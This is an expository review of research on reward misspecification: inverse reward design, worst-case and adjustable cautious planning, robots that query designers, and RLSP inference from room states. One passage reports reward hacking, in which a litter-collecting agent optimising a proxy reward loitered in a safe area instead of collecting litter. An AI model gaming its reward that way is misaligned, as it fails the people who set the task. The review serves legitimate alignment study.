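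All the methods did worse with classifier features. The classifier had to label every lava cell dirt, grass or target, so there was a good chance that it would label at least one a target, and the literal robot would then head for it. For inverse reward design, the inference became harder. The training behaviour now depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the measurements, but the candidate rewards were still linear. The robot had to find a linear reward that explained the behaviour reasonably well and also work out how uncertain to be about it. With raw observations, the proxy was already linear, so a matching reward was much easier to find.

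The experiments show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they give little evidence of how often that will be. One conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper accepted the toy problems as a proof of concept but wanted to see a real-world task with a reward obtained from a person. Another noted that the researchers had designed the test problems specifically for inverse reward design. In all four conditions, the researchers picked the proxy rewards at random or set the values themselves, and they left studies with human designers to future work.

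The outcome measure also favours caution, since a robot that never moved would have entered no lava and received a perfect score. The only unfamiliar terrain was harmful, so the experiments could not show what the robot loses by avoiding unfamiliar things that are good.

### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede this drawback. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids lava, but it also avoids "potentially good things, like a giant pot of gold". In the example, if lava turns out to be worth +10, the cautious robot gets −6 when it could have had +7. Raising the good possibility from +10 to +1,000 would not change its choice, because it considers only the bad one.

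The rule also ignores how likely the bad possibility is. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that lava is bad. A robot that drew 10 candidate rewards would have about a 10% chance of drawing one that penalizes lava, so it would usually cross. A robot that drew 1,000 would almost certainly draw one, so it would almost never cross. The robot's caution would then depend, arbitrarily, on how much computing its programmers allowed it.

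Penalising uncertainty directly can make a robot avoid terrain that could not hurt it. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combined cautious planning with questions to the designer in a 12-by-12 grid. One version used the worst case at each step, and the other scored each state by its average reward minus a multiple of the variance. With a multiple of 0.05, the variance rule keeps the robot out of the lava in the example above, since the lava route scores −3 − (0.05 × 100) = −8. But if the unfamiliar terrain were worth either 0 or +1,000, with equal probability, its variance would be 250,000 and the robot would avoid it. A worst-case robot would still take the 3-step route. Liampas lists "blindness to success" as a limitation of simple cautious planners.

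Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer would be crucial to using the posterior well, since the robot could learn from a single answer whether it was looking at lava or gold.

### Choosing how cautious to be

A different response is to make caution adjustable. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) criticised worst-case planning as overly conservative, giving the example of a robot that will not cross a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava. They argued that the right degree of caution depends on what is at stake. A self-driving car should treat a strange object on the road as a hazard, but a vacuum cleaner can be less cautious about a new floor pattern because a mistake would do less harm. Even a car can be too cautious, for instance if it never merges onto a busy motorway.

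Their method scores a plan by a mixture of two averages:

score = λ × (average over all candidates) + (1 − λ) × (average over the worst few per cent)

The second average is called conditional value at risk. With λ at 1 the robot uses only the mean reward, and with λ at 0 it considers only the bad tail. In the lava example with equal odds, the worst 5% of outcomes for the lava route are all −13, so its score is −3λ − 13(1 − λ). The robot crosses if λ is above 0.7. If the probability of bad lava falls to 1%, the worst 5% is one-fifth −13 and four-fifths +7, which averages +3, so even the most cautious robot crosses. Unlike strict worst-case planning, the method accounts for how likely the harm is.

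A fully cautious robot can behave in opposite ways on the same evidence, depending on the reference point it uses to judge its performance. Brown and colleagues gave a robot a demonstration that passed only through white cells, leaving it unsure how bad red cells were. When the robot looked at total reward, it took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might carry penalties too and a short path limited the total. When it measured its performance relative to the demonstrator, it avoided red completely, because the demonstrator had crossed white cells as well and entering red was the main way to do worse.

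*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movement and to environments whose dynamics the agent doesn't know in advance. In one test, which closely resembles Lavaland, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target on a table that also contained a region of uncertain reward. The agent learned from five comparisons between demonstrations that never entered the region, so the inferred weight for the region ranged from −1 to +1. The researchers then moved the target so that the region was sometimes in the way.

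| Method | Average steps in the uncertain region | Average steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable caution (λ = 0.15) | 1.7 | 102.0 |
| Mean reward | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Single best-fitting reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| An imitation method (GAIL) | 2.3 | 5.1 |

The mean reward and the best-fitting reward both happened to give the region a positive weight, so agents that used them went in often. The cautious agent stayed out without spending less time at the target. The imitation method also stayed out but hardly ever reached the target, so avoidance alone is a poor measure. The exact differences are not very reliable, because each method had three training runs and results varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 35 steps for the mean-reward agent's time in the region.

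Javed and colleagues found that caution helped against reward hacking in a litter-collecting task. In the demonstrations, good performance correlated with time spent in the safe white area, and the best-fitting reward gave that time a small positive weight. The agent that optimized this reward seemed to collect reward by staying there, and picked up 2.6 pieces of litter on average. The cautious agent also considered rewards that gave white floor zero or negative weight, and it picked up 8.4. Caution made the agent more active because standing still was good under only some of the candidate rewards.

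More caution was not always safer in practice. Training sometimes became unstable when λ was close to 0, the most cautious setting. In one navigation task, the agent trained with λ = 0 earned less reward than the agent trained with λ = 0.2, both on average and in the worst cases.

Nobody seems to have run a new test in Lavaland in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is Liu, Sun and Zheng's *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). Their agent has a proxy reward and a reference policy, which is an existing way of behaving. It assumes that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy in the situations the reference policy visits, and plans for the worst true reward that fits this assumption. They proved that the agent's true reward will exceed the reference policy's by at least r times the agent's normalised proxy score, minus a penalty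 that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from the reference policy.

This guarantee covers only agents that stay within situations the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the correlation places no limit on the true reward, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. The agent therefore treats unvisited states like the lava, although it makes no inference about how a designer chose the proxy, and somebody has to supply r. In five environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. That advantage is unsurprising because their method optimises worst-case return, but they also report higher average reward and less variation across a wide range of correlations. The agent would still miss the pot of gold, since it assumes the worst about every unvisited state and so has no reason to visit one.

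## The view that the designer has to be asked

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids lava but never learns whether lava is harmful. Alice's proxy reward gives no evidence about this, because she wrote it for places without lava. Several groups of researchers have concluded that a single reward is too little evidence and that the robot should ask its designer to make more choices. Their proposals differ mainly in how much the robot, rather than the designer, decides what the next choice will be about.

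### A separate reward for each environment

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* still relies on the designer to specify the reward, but has her write a separate proxy for each environment. Separate proxies help because when a designer tunes one reward for several environments at once, a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one often spoils it in another. To combine the proxies, the robot assumes that she wrote each one independently of the others.

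A real designer can easily violate that assumption. Suppose Alice writes the detour proxy for her grass map, then copies its numbers to a second map with the same two routes. The robot counts her one decision as two, and its probability for the high grass penalty rises from 0.79 to 0.93. It would become overconfident in the same way about any mistake she carried from map to map.

The researchers tested the method on 30 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant used sliders to set the weights for a grid-navigation task, once separately for each of five environments and once for all five together. The researchers measured regret, the true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour, in 100 new environments. In a second study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm, covering its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a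 vase and the table. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one joint reward and led to 69.8% less regret, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

Some of that gain could have come from the inference rather than from splitting up the work. To check, the researchers applied the same inference to the rewards that participants had written for all five environments together. This reduced regret, but the separate rewards still did better.

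In follow-up studies, the advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. The two methods performed about equally with only two types per map, because the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, because the designer had to weigh every type on every map anyway. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. The studies also showed a trade-off in the choice of maps. If many different rewards produce the right path on a map, the designer finishes quickly, but the robot learns little from her answer.

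In all of these studies, participants could see the path they were supposed to produce. The researchers showed it so that everyone would interpret the task the same way. As a result, the studies measured how well people translate known behaviour into numbers. They did not measure whether people notice what they have forgotten, because the displayed path already took every feature into account.

### What the best option hides

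*Active Inverse Reward Design* makes a more basic objection. Inverse reward design learns only which behaviour is best in training, and many preferences don't affect that. In the paper's example, Alice designs the reward for an assistant that buys flights. She wants a cheap flight, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight. She then adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, and the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight, which is the one she wants. She thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never picked one by mistake. On its next search, it buys a cheap overnight flight that she would have paid to avoid.

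The details below are one way to fill in the story. Each value is the price plus Alice's penalties, with a minus sign.

| Flight | Value if she doesn't mind red-eyes | Value if a red-eye costs her $3 |
|---|---|---|
| $6, one stop, overnight | −11 | −14 |
| $7, nonstop, overnight | −7 | −10 |
| $8, one stop, daytime | −13 | −13 |

The $7 flight is the best in both columns, so a reward that selects it cannot show which column is correct. If beta is 1 and the two columns start out equally likely, seeing Alice choose that flight from all three only lowers the probability that she minds red-eyes to 0.49.

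The other two flights swap places between the columns. The assistant therefore offers her two rewards that both ignore stops. One selects the $6 flight and the other selects the $8 flight. She chooses the second reward, and the probability that she minds red-eyes rises to 0.86. Although she doesn't want either flight, her choice between them gives the assistant evidence about red-eyes that her favourite flight could not.

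Comparisons between inferior options can also provide far more information in total. If a perfectly reliable designer picks the best of ten proxies, her choice has ten possible outcomes. A series of pairwise comparisons could establish her complete ranking of the ten, out of more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

### Choosing the question

To find the useful comparison, *Active Inverse Reward Design* uses information gain, a standard rule for choosing questions. It favours the question whose answer will reduce the robot's uncertainty most on average. The rule measures uncertainty as entropy, written H, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome.

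information gain = H(answer) − average over candidate rewards of H(answer if that candidate is true)

The first term is high when the robot can't predict Alice's answer. The second subtracts the unpredictability due to randomness in Alice's choice. If she values two flights equally under every candidate reward, she is equally likely to pick either, so both terms equal one bit and the robot learns nothing by asking. In the example above, the expected gain is about 0.02 bits for a choice among all three flights and about 0.30 bits for a choice between the $6 and $8 flights.

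In what the paper calls a discrete query, the robot offers a small set of complete reward functions. It builds the set by repeatedly adding the reward that most increases the information gain. It works out the behaviour for every reward in its pool beforehand, so it doesn't have to plan while Alice waits. The small set also makes the normalising constant quicker to calculate, because the calculation covers only the rewards on offer.

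Discrete queries can be hard to answer, because two rewards that differ in many weights may lead to behaviours that are each better in some respects. The alternative is a feature query, in which Alice sets the weights of one or a few features and the robot fixes the rest. She could do this with sliders, watching the behaviour change as she moves them. The robot also chooses the values of the fixed weights, because they determine which trade-offs she sees.

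### How well the questions worked in simulation

The researchers tested these queries in 2018 on simulated designers, with 20 queries in each experiment. One task was to choose among 100 flights, each described by 20 randomly generated features. The other was to navigate a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, some to approach ("hot") and some to avoid ("cold"). The robot learned in one training environment, then used its average inferred reward to plan in 100 new ones.

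Even randomly chosen small queries led to lower regret than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Full inverse reward design amounts to a single query containing every possible proxy, which the researchers repeated 20 times for a fair comparison. It did better on the first question, when the robot had not yet found the best training behaviour. Repeating it after that added little, while small queries kept revealing how Alice ranked the alternatives. Choosing the small queries by information gain worked much better than choosing them at random.

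The robot could also infer a true reward more complicated than any it asked about. The researchers gave the simulated designer a reward in which features interacted, and the robot learned it by asking about simple weighted sums of features. When the robot wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum, it became nearly certain of its answer but performed badly in new environments. Asking more questions would not correct this error, because all the rewards the robot was considering were wrong.

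The researchers tested the method under favourable conditions, with a simulated designer and no real users. The designer answered according to the same noisily rational formula, with the same beta of 0.5, that the robot used to interpret her answers. The comparison of query sizes also assumed that people answer large queries as accurately as small ones, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic.

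They also acknowledge that the method cannot infer a weight for a feature absent from the training environment. The red-eye question worked because Alice's training flights included red-eyes. To ask her about lava, the robot would have to add lava to the map.

### Choosing the environment

A small independent project in 2023, which also tested cautious planners on a 12-by-12 grid, asked the designer each query in a batch of several environments. Its simulated robot behaved almost optimally after about 30 updates, compared with about 50 when all the queries concerned one environment. It needed about 40 when new features appeared from batch to batch. But the designer had to answer each query once for every environment in the batch, so a single query could require ten answers.

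In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot chooses the environment itself. He and Dragan observe that designers already write a reward, eventually come across a situation where it fails, and revise it. Their method exposes those situations earlier, during development. After Alice writes each proxy reward, the robot updates its beliefs using the likelihood from inverse reward design. It then samples candidate environments from a large collection, estimates how much it would learn from the reward Alice would write for each, and shows her the most informative one. She can write a reward for that environment alone or revise her existing reward so that it works there and in the earlier environments.

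He and Dragan tried this on a simplified driving task in which a car must merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. They compared it with showing the designer either random environments or the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the robot's choices led to lower regret than either alternative. The environments it chose also tended to be edge cases for the current reward, although the robot was not searching for failures. One was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, which looked easy but made the car crash. A likely reason is that an environment is informative when the rewards the robot still treats as plausible lead to different driving there. The current reward is then quite likely to be one that leads to bad driving.

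He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write rewards for the driving they personally preferred, which tests unstated preferences better than copying a displayed path. There was no true reward to compare against, so they counted violations of seven criteria, such as colliding or leaving the road. The environments the robot chose led to the fewest violations on average. In some of the environments that experts rated most clearly as edge cases, the car violated none of the criteria. In several of these, it passed another vehicle with almost no room to spare, which a count of collisions alone would have missed.

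The method needs a simulator and a set of development environments that covers what the robot will meet after deployment. In the driving task, the environments differed only in the positions of the cars and obstacles, so the robot could not have proposed an icy road. The method also has to solve a planning problem for every combination of a sampled reward and a candidate environment, which is the main limit on its speed.

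In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the robot also designs the environment, but it asks a person which of two paths they prefer. The robot samples contrasting sets of weights from its current beliefs, finds a good path for each, and searches for an environment in which a pair of these paths would make the most informative question. In a study, 25 people each answered six questions per task. For a delivery robot choosing between types of road surface, the inferred rewards had a median correlation of 0.78 with the true ones, compared with 0.57 when the questions used random paths in random environments. For carrying a cup over a cluttered table, the medians were 0.97 and 0.75, but that difference was not statistically significant.

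It is still unsettled whether to ask the designer about rewards or paths. *Active Inverse Reward Design* argues for rewards, partly because one slider covers hundreds of possible rewards and partly because a path that is optimal for some reward is easier to understand than a random one. The second reason also applies to well-chosen paths, and Tung and colleagues found some support for it. Their participants gave the designed comparisons a median ease rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the random ones.

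### Asking about what the designer neglected

Two papers from 2026 use a person's earlier behaviour to decide which features to ask about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been too busy with the cup to attend to it.

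To represent this, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own beta, which reflects how much attention the person paid to it:

P(path) ∝ exp(sum over features of beta_i × weight_i × feature_i)

If either beta_i or weight_i is zero, the feature disappears from the formula, so the robot cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether the person is indifferent to the feature or wasn't paying attention to it. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been controlling them. It tells the person which of these features it is uncertain about and asks her to demonstrate the task again with them in mind. In simulation and in a study with a physical robot arm, the robot recovered the true reward better with these requests than with random ones.

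This still relies on the designer to do what she struggled with the first time. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), she only has to choose between two paths. The robot keeps what it learned about the features she controlled well, discards its estimates for the ones she neglected, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. This leaves it most uncertain about the neglected features, so the information-gain rule selects questions about them without further instruction. In two simulated tasks, the robot performed 13.0% better on average after five questions than it did with standard questioning, and 30.8% better in the best case.

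Before each question, the robot can also name the feature it wants to learn about. In a study with 12 people, this improved the inferred reward and made the questions easier to answer. But in simulation, when the person had neglected only one feature, the benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others. Similarly, one participant in the study wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

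### The reach and the cost of a question

The main objection to asking the designer is that a robot can only ask about features it can represent. Every method here starts from a set of features that somebody supplied. If Alice's robot has no feature for broken vases, it cannot deliberately construct two paths that differ in whether the vase breaks.

Showing Alice the robot's behaviour, rather than asking her about weights, partly answers this. She sees the whole path, including things the robot has no feature for, so she may notice the vase. He and Dragan let her add a feature at that point, and the robot then recomputes what her earlier rewards imply with the new feature included. But this requires that the simulation show vases breaking and that she be watching for it.

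Answering questions also takes effort from the designer, which the inference was meant to save. A robot that asked about every object in the room would take up more of Alice's time than writing a list of constraints would. However, a question can help people recognise a preference they would not have recalled. Alice forgot to mention the vase, but she could easily answer a question about it.

The evidence that such questions take little effort to answer is mixed. Merker and colleagues compared the workload of participants who chose between paths with that of a separate group who had guided a robot arm by hand. Choosing was far less physically demanding, at 3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload scale. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not significant, and it shrank to 20.1 against 22.7 when they excluded physical demand. The questions were also easier than they would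 be in practice, because participants knew in advance all four things that mattered in the task and the robot had exact information about which feature needed attention. Outside the study, a robot would have to infer this, and if it wrongly classed a feature as irrelevant, it would be unlikely to ask about it.

An agent can ask fewer questions by asking only when the answer could change its plan. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, has the agent treat every feature as off limits until the user says it may be changed. The agent then chooses which features to ask about so as to minimise the largest possible regret. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same researchers, addresses a companion problem, finding the fewest questions that will either identify a safe plan or prove that none exists. Alice's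 robot would have no reason to ask about a lamp that is nowhere near a useful route, and it would take the detour until she answered its question about the vase. However, if its description of the room left out the vase, it would neither avoid the vase nor ask about it.

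## The view that the state of the world shows what people want

Shah and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who have been acting in a place have already optimised it for what they want. A robot that arrives later can therefore treat its first view of the place as evidence about preferences that nobody mentioned. For example, Alice has spent years in her house walking round the vase, wiping the floor and putting things back where she likes them, so a robot that looks around first could avoid asking her many questions.

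The robot in this proposal never sees Alice act, so it has to infer what she did from the state of the room when somebody switches it on.

### Effort as evidence

*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of walking into a room with an elaborate house of cards. Visitors would take care not to knock it down, even if they had never seen one before. They know that cards don't stack themselves, so somebody must have put a lot of effort into building it, and nobody would do that without caring about the result.

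Keeping something intact also takes effort. Shah and Krasheninnikov argue that if Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would certainly have broken it by now, and if she didn't care either way, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. The remaining explanation is that she wants it intact. Similarly, a clean floor is evidence that she wants it clean, because someone who didn't mind dirt would eventually have walked across it in dirty shoes. But dust settles on the vase whatever Alice wants, so it is not evidence that she likes dusty vases.

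The robot can learn about a preference only if acting on it would leave a trace. In Shah and colleagues' room, the carpet looks the same however often Alice walks on it, so the robot can't tell whether she minds people walking there. Jeon and colleagues describe a carpet that does show footprints, where people can reach their goal by crossing the carpet or taking a paved path. Because the carpet is pristine, the robot can reasonably infer that people have been avoiding the carpet and that it should too.

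There is good evidence that people reason this way. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 participants 23 pictures of a small room with one or more doors, three possible goals and a pile of cookie crumbs that someone had dropped on the way through. Participants judged which goal the person had been heading for and, if the room had several doors, which one the person had used. The researchers' model added up the possible paths that could have left crumbs in that spot, giving more weight to efficient ones. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the average judgments, even though the researchers had set its parameters before collecting any data. The task was simpler than interpreting a real room, because participants knew that the person had walked straight to one of the three goals.

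Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review related findings in *Traces of Our Past*. Preschool children can estimate how hard an arrangement of objects was to build. Adults tend to take order as a sign that someone has been there, but this tendency can disappear or reverse when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order.

### A vase that Alice has walked past

Suppose that going round the vase takes Alice one extra step, which lowers her reward by 1, and that breaking it lowers her reward by either 4 or 0. The robot gives these two possibilities equal probability and sets beta to 1. It knows that she has crossed the room once, and it sees that the vase is intact. The direct path would have broken the vase, so she must have gone round.

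If she cares about the vase, the detour is worth −1 to her and the direct path −4, so she takes the detour with probability exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−4)), or 0.95. If she doesn't care, the direct path is worth 0 and she takes the detour with probability 0.27. The probability that she cares therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.27), which is 0.78.

If she has crossed the room three times, the vase is intact only if she went round it every time. If each crossing was a separate choice, the robot multiplies the probabilities that she went round it each time.

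| Times Alice passed the vase | Chance it is intact if she cares | Chance it is intact if she doesn't | Probability that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The first row could describe a vase in a corner that Alice never goes near. The vase would be intact whatever she wanted, so the robot learns nothing about her preferences from it.

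A third possibility is that Alice would gain 4 from breaking the vase, in which case she would go round it less than 1% of the time. Adding this possibility reproduces the rest of Shah and Krasheninnikov's argument. With equal priors on all three possibilities, seeing her go round the vase once leaves a probability of about 0.005 that she wants it broken and 0.22 that she is indifferent. One such crossing is therefore enough to rule out that she wants the vase broken, but it takes several to rule out indifference.

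The robot can use all three crossings as evidence only because a broken vase stays broken. If someone replaced broken vases every night, an intact one would be evidence only about what had happened since the last replacement. The robot therefore needs to know the room's dynamics, including which changes are permanent and which happen on their own.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how easy it is to avoid the vase by accident. Shah and colleagues rely on relatively few behaviors leaving it intact. After one crossing, the probability that Alice cares about the vase is 0.70 if there are two equally short detours instead of one, and 0.56 if there are ten. The drop makes sense if the detours are really different, because an indifferent person in a wide-open room would usually avoid the vase. If the ten detours are nearly the same path, the drop comes only from the duplicates problem,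 in which near-copies inflate an option's probability.

Jeon and colleagues suggest an alternative that treats the state itself as the choice and scores each possible state by the average reward of all the histories that end in it. This method doesn't count paths, so in this example the answer stays at 0.78 however many equally short detours there are. But the average gives aimless histories the same weight as sensible ones, which could distort the scores in a larger room.

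### Summing over the possible pasts

A real robot would rarely know how many times Alice had crossed the room, but it can average over the possibilities without deciding which one happened. If it considers one crossing and three crossings equally likely, the chance of an intact vase is the average of the two rows, which is 0.91 if she cares and 0.14 if she doesn't. The probability that she cares is then 0.86.

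Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), does this for every history that could have led to the observed state. They write s₀ for that state and assume that Alice had been acting for T time steps beforehand, starting from a state they call s₋T. The reward is linear, with a list of weights w. The probability of a complete history is

P(history | w) = P(s₋T) × product over steps of [P(action | state, w) × P(next state | state, action)]

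The first factor in the brackets models Alice as noisily rational. At each step, she chooses an action based on the total reward she expects to follow from it. The second factor is the dynamics. The formula has no separate beta, which is equivalent to setting beta to 1, so the size of the weights determines how reliable her choices are.

The robot sees only the last state of the history, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end there:

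P(s₀ | w) = sum over histories ending in s₀ of P(history | w)

The likelihood of a set of reward weights is the probability of the observed state under those weights, summed over every history that could have led to it. An intact vase is more probable under weights that make a person careful with vases than under weights that ignore them. The sum includes histories in which the person did something pointless, such as circling the room twice, but these contribute little because they are improbable.

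The inference depends on the features and dynamics that the researchers supply. If the reward could be any function of the state, then a reward of 1 for the observed room and 0 for every other would explain the room very well, but it would only reward the robot for leaving everything as it was. Restricting the reward to a short list of sensible features, such as the number of broken vases, rules out rewards of that kind. Shah and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the features and dynamics are known, and they present the work as a demonstration of the idea.

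### Adjusting the weights

To find the weights that best explain the room, RLSP starts with a guess and improves it in small steps. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which the log of the likelihood rises fastest:

gradient of ln P(s₀ | w) = sum over histories of P(history | s₀, w) × gradient of ln P(history | w)

The algorithm computes how the weights should change to make each possible history more likely. It then averages these changes, counting a change more heavily if its history is more probable given the observed room and the current guess.

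When every action has a certain outcome, the change for a single history has a simple form:

gradient of ln P(history | w) = features in that history − features expected of someone with weights w

In the example with one crossing and one detour, the weight for a broken vase starts at 0. Someone with that weight would break the vase with probability 0.73. The only history that fits the room contains no broken vases, so the gradient is 0 − 0.73 = −0.73, and the weight should fall. At a weight of −4, a breakage is unlikely and the gradient is only −0.05.

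The gradient never reaches zero here, so on this evidence alone the weight would keep falling forever. Shah and colleagues avoid this by adding a bell-curve prior that favours weights near zero. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, the weight for a broken vase settles at about −0.60 after one crossing and −1.29 after three. The size of the inferred weight therefore depends on the amount of evidence and the width of the prior, as well as on how much Alice minds.

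Inferring preferences from an observed state requires a correction for chance events. Suppose Alice opened a window and a gust scattered her papers. The observed state has papers on the floor, but she chose only to open the window, without knowing what the wind would do. The usual gradient for inverse reinforcement learning omits this correction because luck averages out over many demonstrations. It can't average out over a single observation, so Shah and colleagues derived an exact gradient that shifts weight from the outcome that occurred to those that could have occurred.

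With five possible actions and ten time steps, Alice could have acted in almost ten million ways, which is far too many histories to list. RLSP instead steps forward through time and keeps two running totals for each state, the probability of reaching it and the contribution to the gradient from all the histories that reach it. Histories that reach the same state at the same time can share these totals. This works for a small grid, where the computer can list every state. A later version, Deep RLSP, samples likely histories instead.

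Shah and colleagues also tried sampling from the whole posterior, but this was slower and noisier, so RLSP returns only the single best-fitting list of weights. A weight near zero may mean that Alice is indifferent to a feature or that the room contained no evidence about it, and the weight alone doesn't show which. Shah and colleagues suggest that the full posterior could support cautious planning and questions to Alice about uncertain features.

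### Six tests in small grid worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five grid worlds, one of which had two versions. In each, they specified a true reward, a proxy reward that ignored part of it, Alice's starting state, and the state in which the robot found the room. The robot inferred reward weights from the state of the room, added them to the proxy, and planned with the sum.

They compared RLSP with three other robots. One followed the proxy alone. Another also had a deviation penalty, which grew as the room's features moved away from their starting values. The last used relative reachability, an impact penalty for making states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing. In the first comparison, RLSP knew where Alice had started.

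| Test | Proxy alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apple collection | No | No | No | Yes |
| Batteries, easy | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Batteries, hard | No | No | No | Yes |
| Far-away vase | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the room with the vase, RLSP inferred a negative weight for broken vases, and the robot went around the vase. RLSP also inferred a small positive weight for standing on carpet, which the true reward did not include, because most of the routes Alice could have taken to her door crossed carpet. Both penalties also protected the vase, so this test alone gives no reason to infer preferences rather than use a penalty.

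The toy train moves along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The train's position was one of the features, so the robot with the deviation penalty immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. RLSP gave a negative weight to a broken train and no weight to any particular position, since none helped to explain the state of the room.

In the apple test, the proxy reward was zero everywhere, so the robot had no written task. It had to infer that it should pick apples from the two already in a basket, which had been empty when Alice began. RLSP inferred a positive weight for apples in the basket and a negative one for apples on the trees, and the robot harvested them. The robot with the deviation penalty stood still, since it could never score above zero.

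In the battery tests, the train stopped unless someone gave it a new battery every ten steps. Alice had started with two batteries, and one was left when the robot arrived. The true reward included a running train and time spent at the purple door. The proxy included both in the easy version but only the door in the hard one. Both penalties counted taking a battery as a side effect, so the robots with these penalties succeeded only in the easy version, and only if the penalty was small. The RLSP robot succeeded in both versions, waiting at the door except when it had to deliver the battery.

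RLSP was partly wrong about Alice's preferences, though. Because the train was running and there was one battery fewer, the algorithm inferred that she wanted the train to run and also that she didn't want batteries. The two preferences are almost indistinguishable when running the train uses up batteries. The mistake did no harm here, but in another house it might lead a robot to dispose of spare batteries.

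The method in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) reduces this kind of ambiguity by having a person change the scene on purpose. The person moves an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, so the moved object is the only possible explanation for the edit. Ngui and colleagues report that such edits can separate features and teach preferences that corrections to the robot's movement cannot. The robot no longer has to infer how the scene came about, but a person has to provide the edits.

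Shah and colleagues designed the far-away vase test to show a limitation of RLSP. The vase stood on the robot's path but far from Alice's shortest route to her goal. She could have broken it only by going far out of her way, and such long histories add very little to the likelihood. RLSP therefore inferred a weight close to zero, and the robot broke the vase. This case corresponds to the first row of the vase calculation, where 0.50 means no evidence. The robot treated the lack of evidence as indifference, just as a robot that averages over good and bad lava treats lava as harmless. A cautious planner with access to the full posterior could have gone around the vase.

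The results show that a robot can extract useful preferences from a single state when the model of the world is right, but not how often real rooms would be so informative. The researchers chose the features and both states, and no real person had lived in any of the rooms. They also tuned the balance between the inferred weights and the proxy for every method that needed one. A designer at home would presumably find this tuning much harder, because she has no true reward to measure the results against.

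### Not knowing where Alice started

A robot usually will not know where Alice started, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a uniform prior, which treats every possible starting state as equally likely.

Suppose there is one vase, and Alice is equally likely to have started somewhere that took her past it once or somewhere that didn't take her past it at all. The chance that the vase is intact is 0.98 if she cares and 0.63 if she doesn't, so if it is intact, the probability that she cares is 0.61. That probability would be 0.78 if we knew she had passed the vase and 0.50 if we knew she hadn't, so uncertainty about where she started weakens the conclusion in the first case and strengthens it in the second.

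Both effects appeared in the tests. In the ordinary room, RLSP inferred a smaller penalty for broken vases, because Alice had no chance to break one in many of the histories it now included. In the room with the far-away vase, the uniform prior included the possibility that she had started at the purple door, and the shortest path from there to her goal went through the vase. The inferred penalty was now large enough that the robot avoided the vase.

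Shah and colleagues say that uncertainty improves the result because it keeps RLSP from relying too heavily on the few histories that fit a known start. But Alice had not started at the purple door, and the robot protected the vase because it gave some weight to a past that never happened. It would have done the same if she had been indifferent to the vase. The uniform prior makes the robot more cautious here without adding evidence about Alice.

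The other tests changed only slightly. The spurious weight on carpets almost disappeared, because the robot now considered many routes that did not cross them. The weight on apples in the basket fell, since one or two might have been there all along, but the robot still harvested. In the battery tests, RLSP gave a tiny positive weight to the train losing its charge. Alice must have supplied the battery exactly two steps before the robot arrived, so if the train began with very little charge, she had let it run down. The robot still delivered the battery in both versions.

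### Not knowing how long Alice has been acting

The robot must also assume a value for T, the time Alice has spent in the room. Shah and colleagues gave the robot wrong values of T and measured how much true reward it earned. They kept the uniform prior over starting states because, with a known starting state, RLSP often detected that no history of the assumed length could lead from that state to the observed one.

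When the assumed time was too short, performance fell. One or two actions could serve many different goals, so the robot remained unsure what Alice wanted even if it could work out exactly what she had done.

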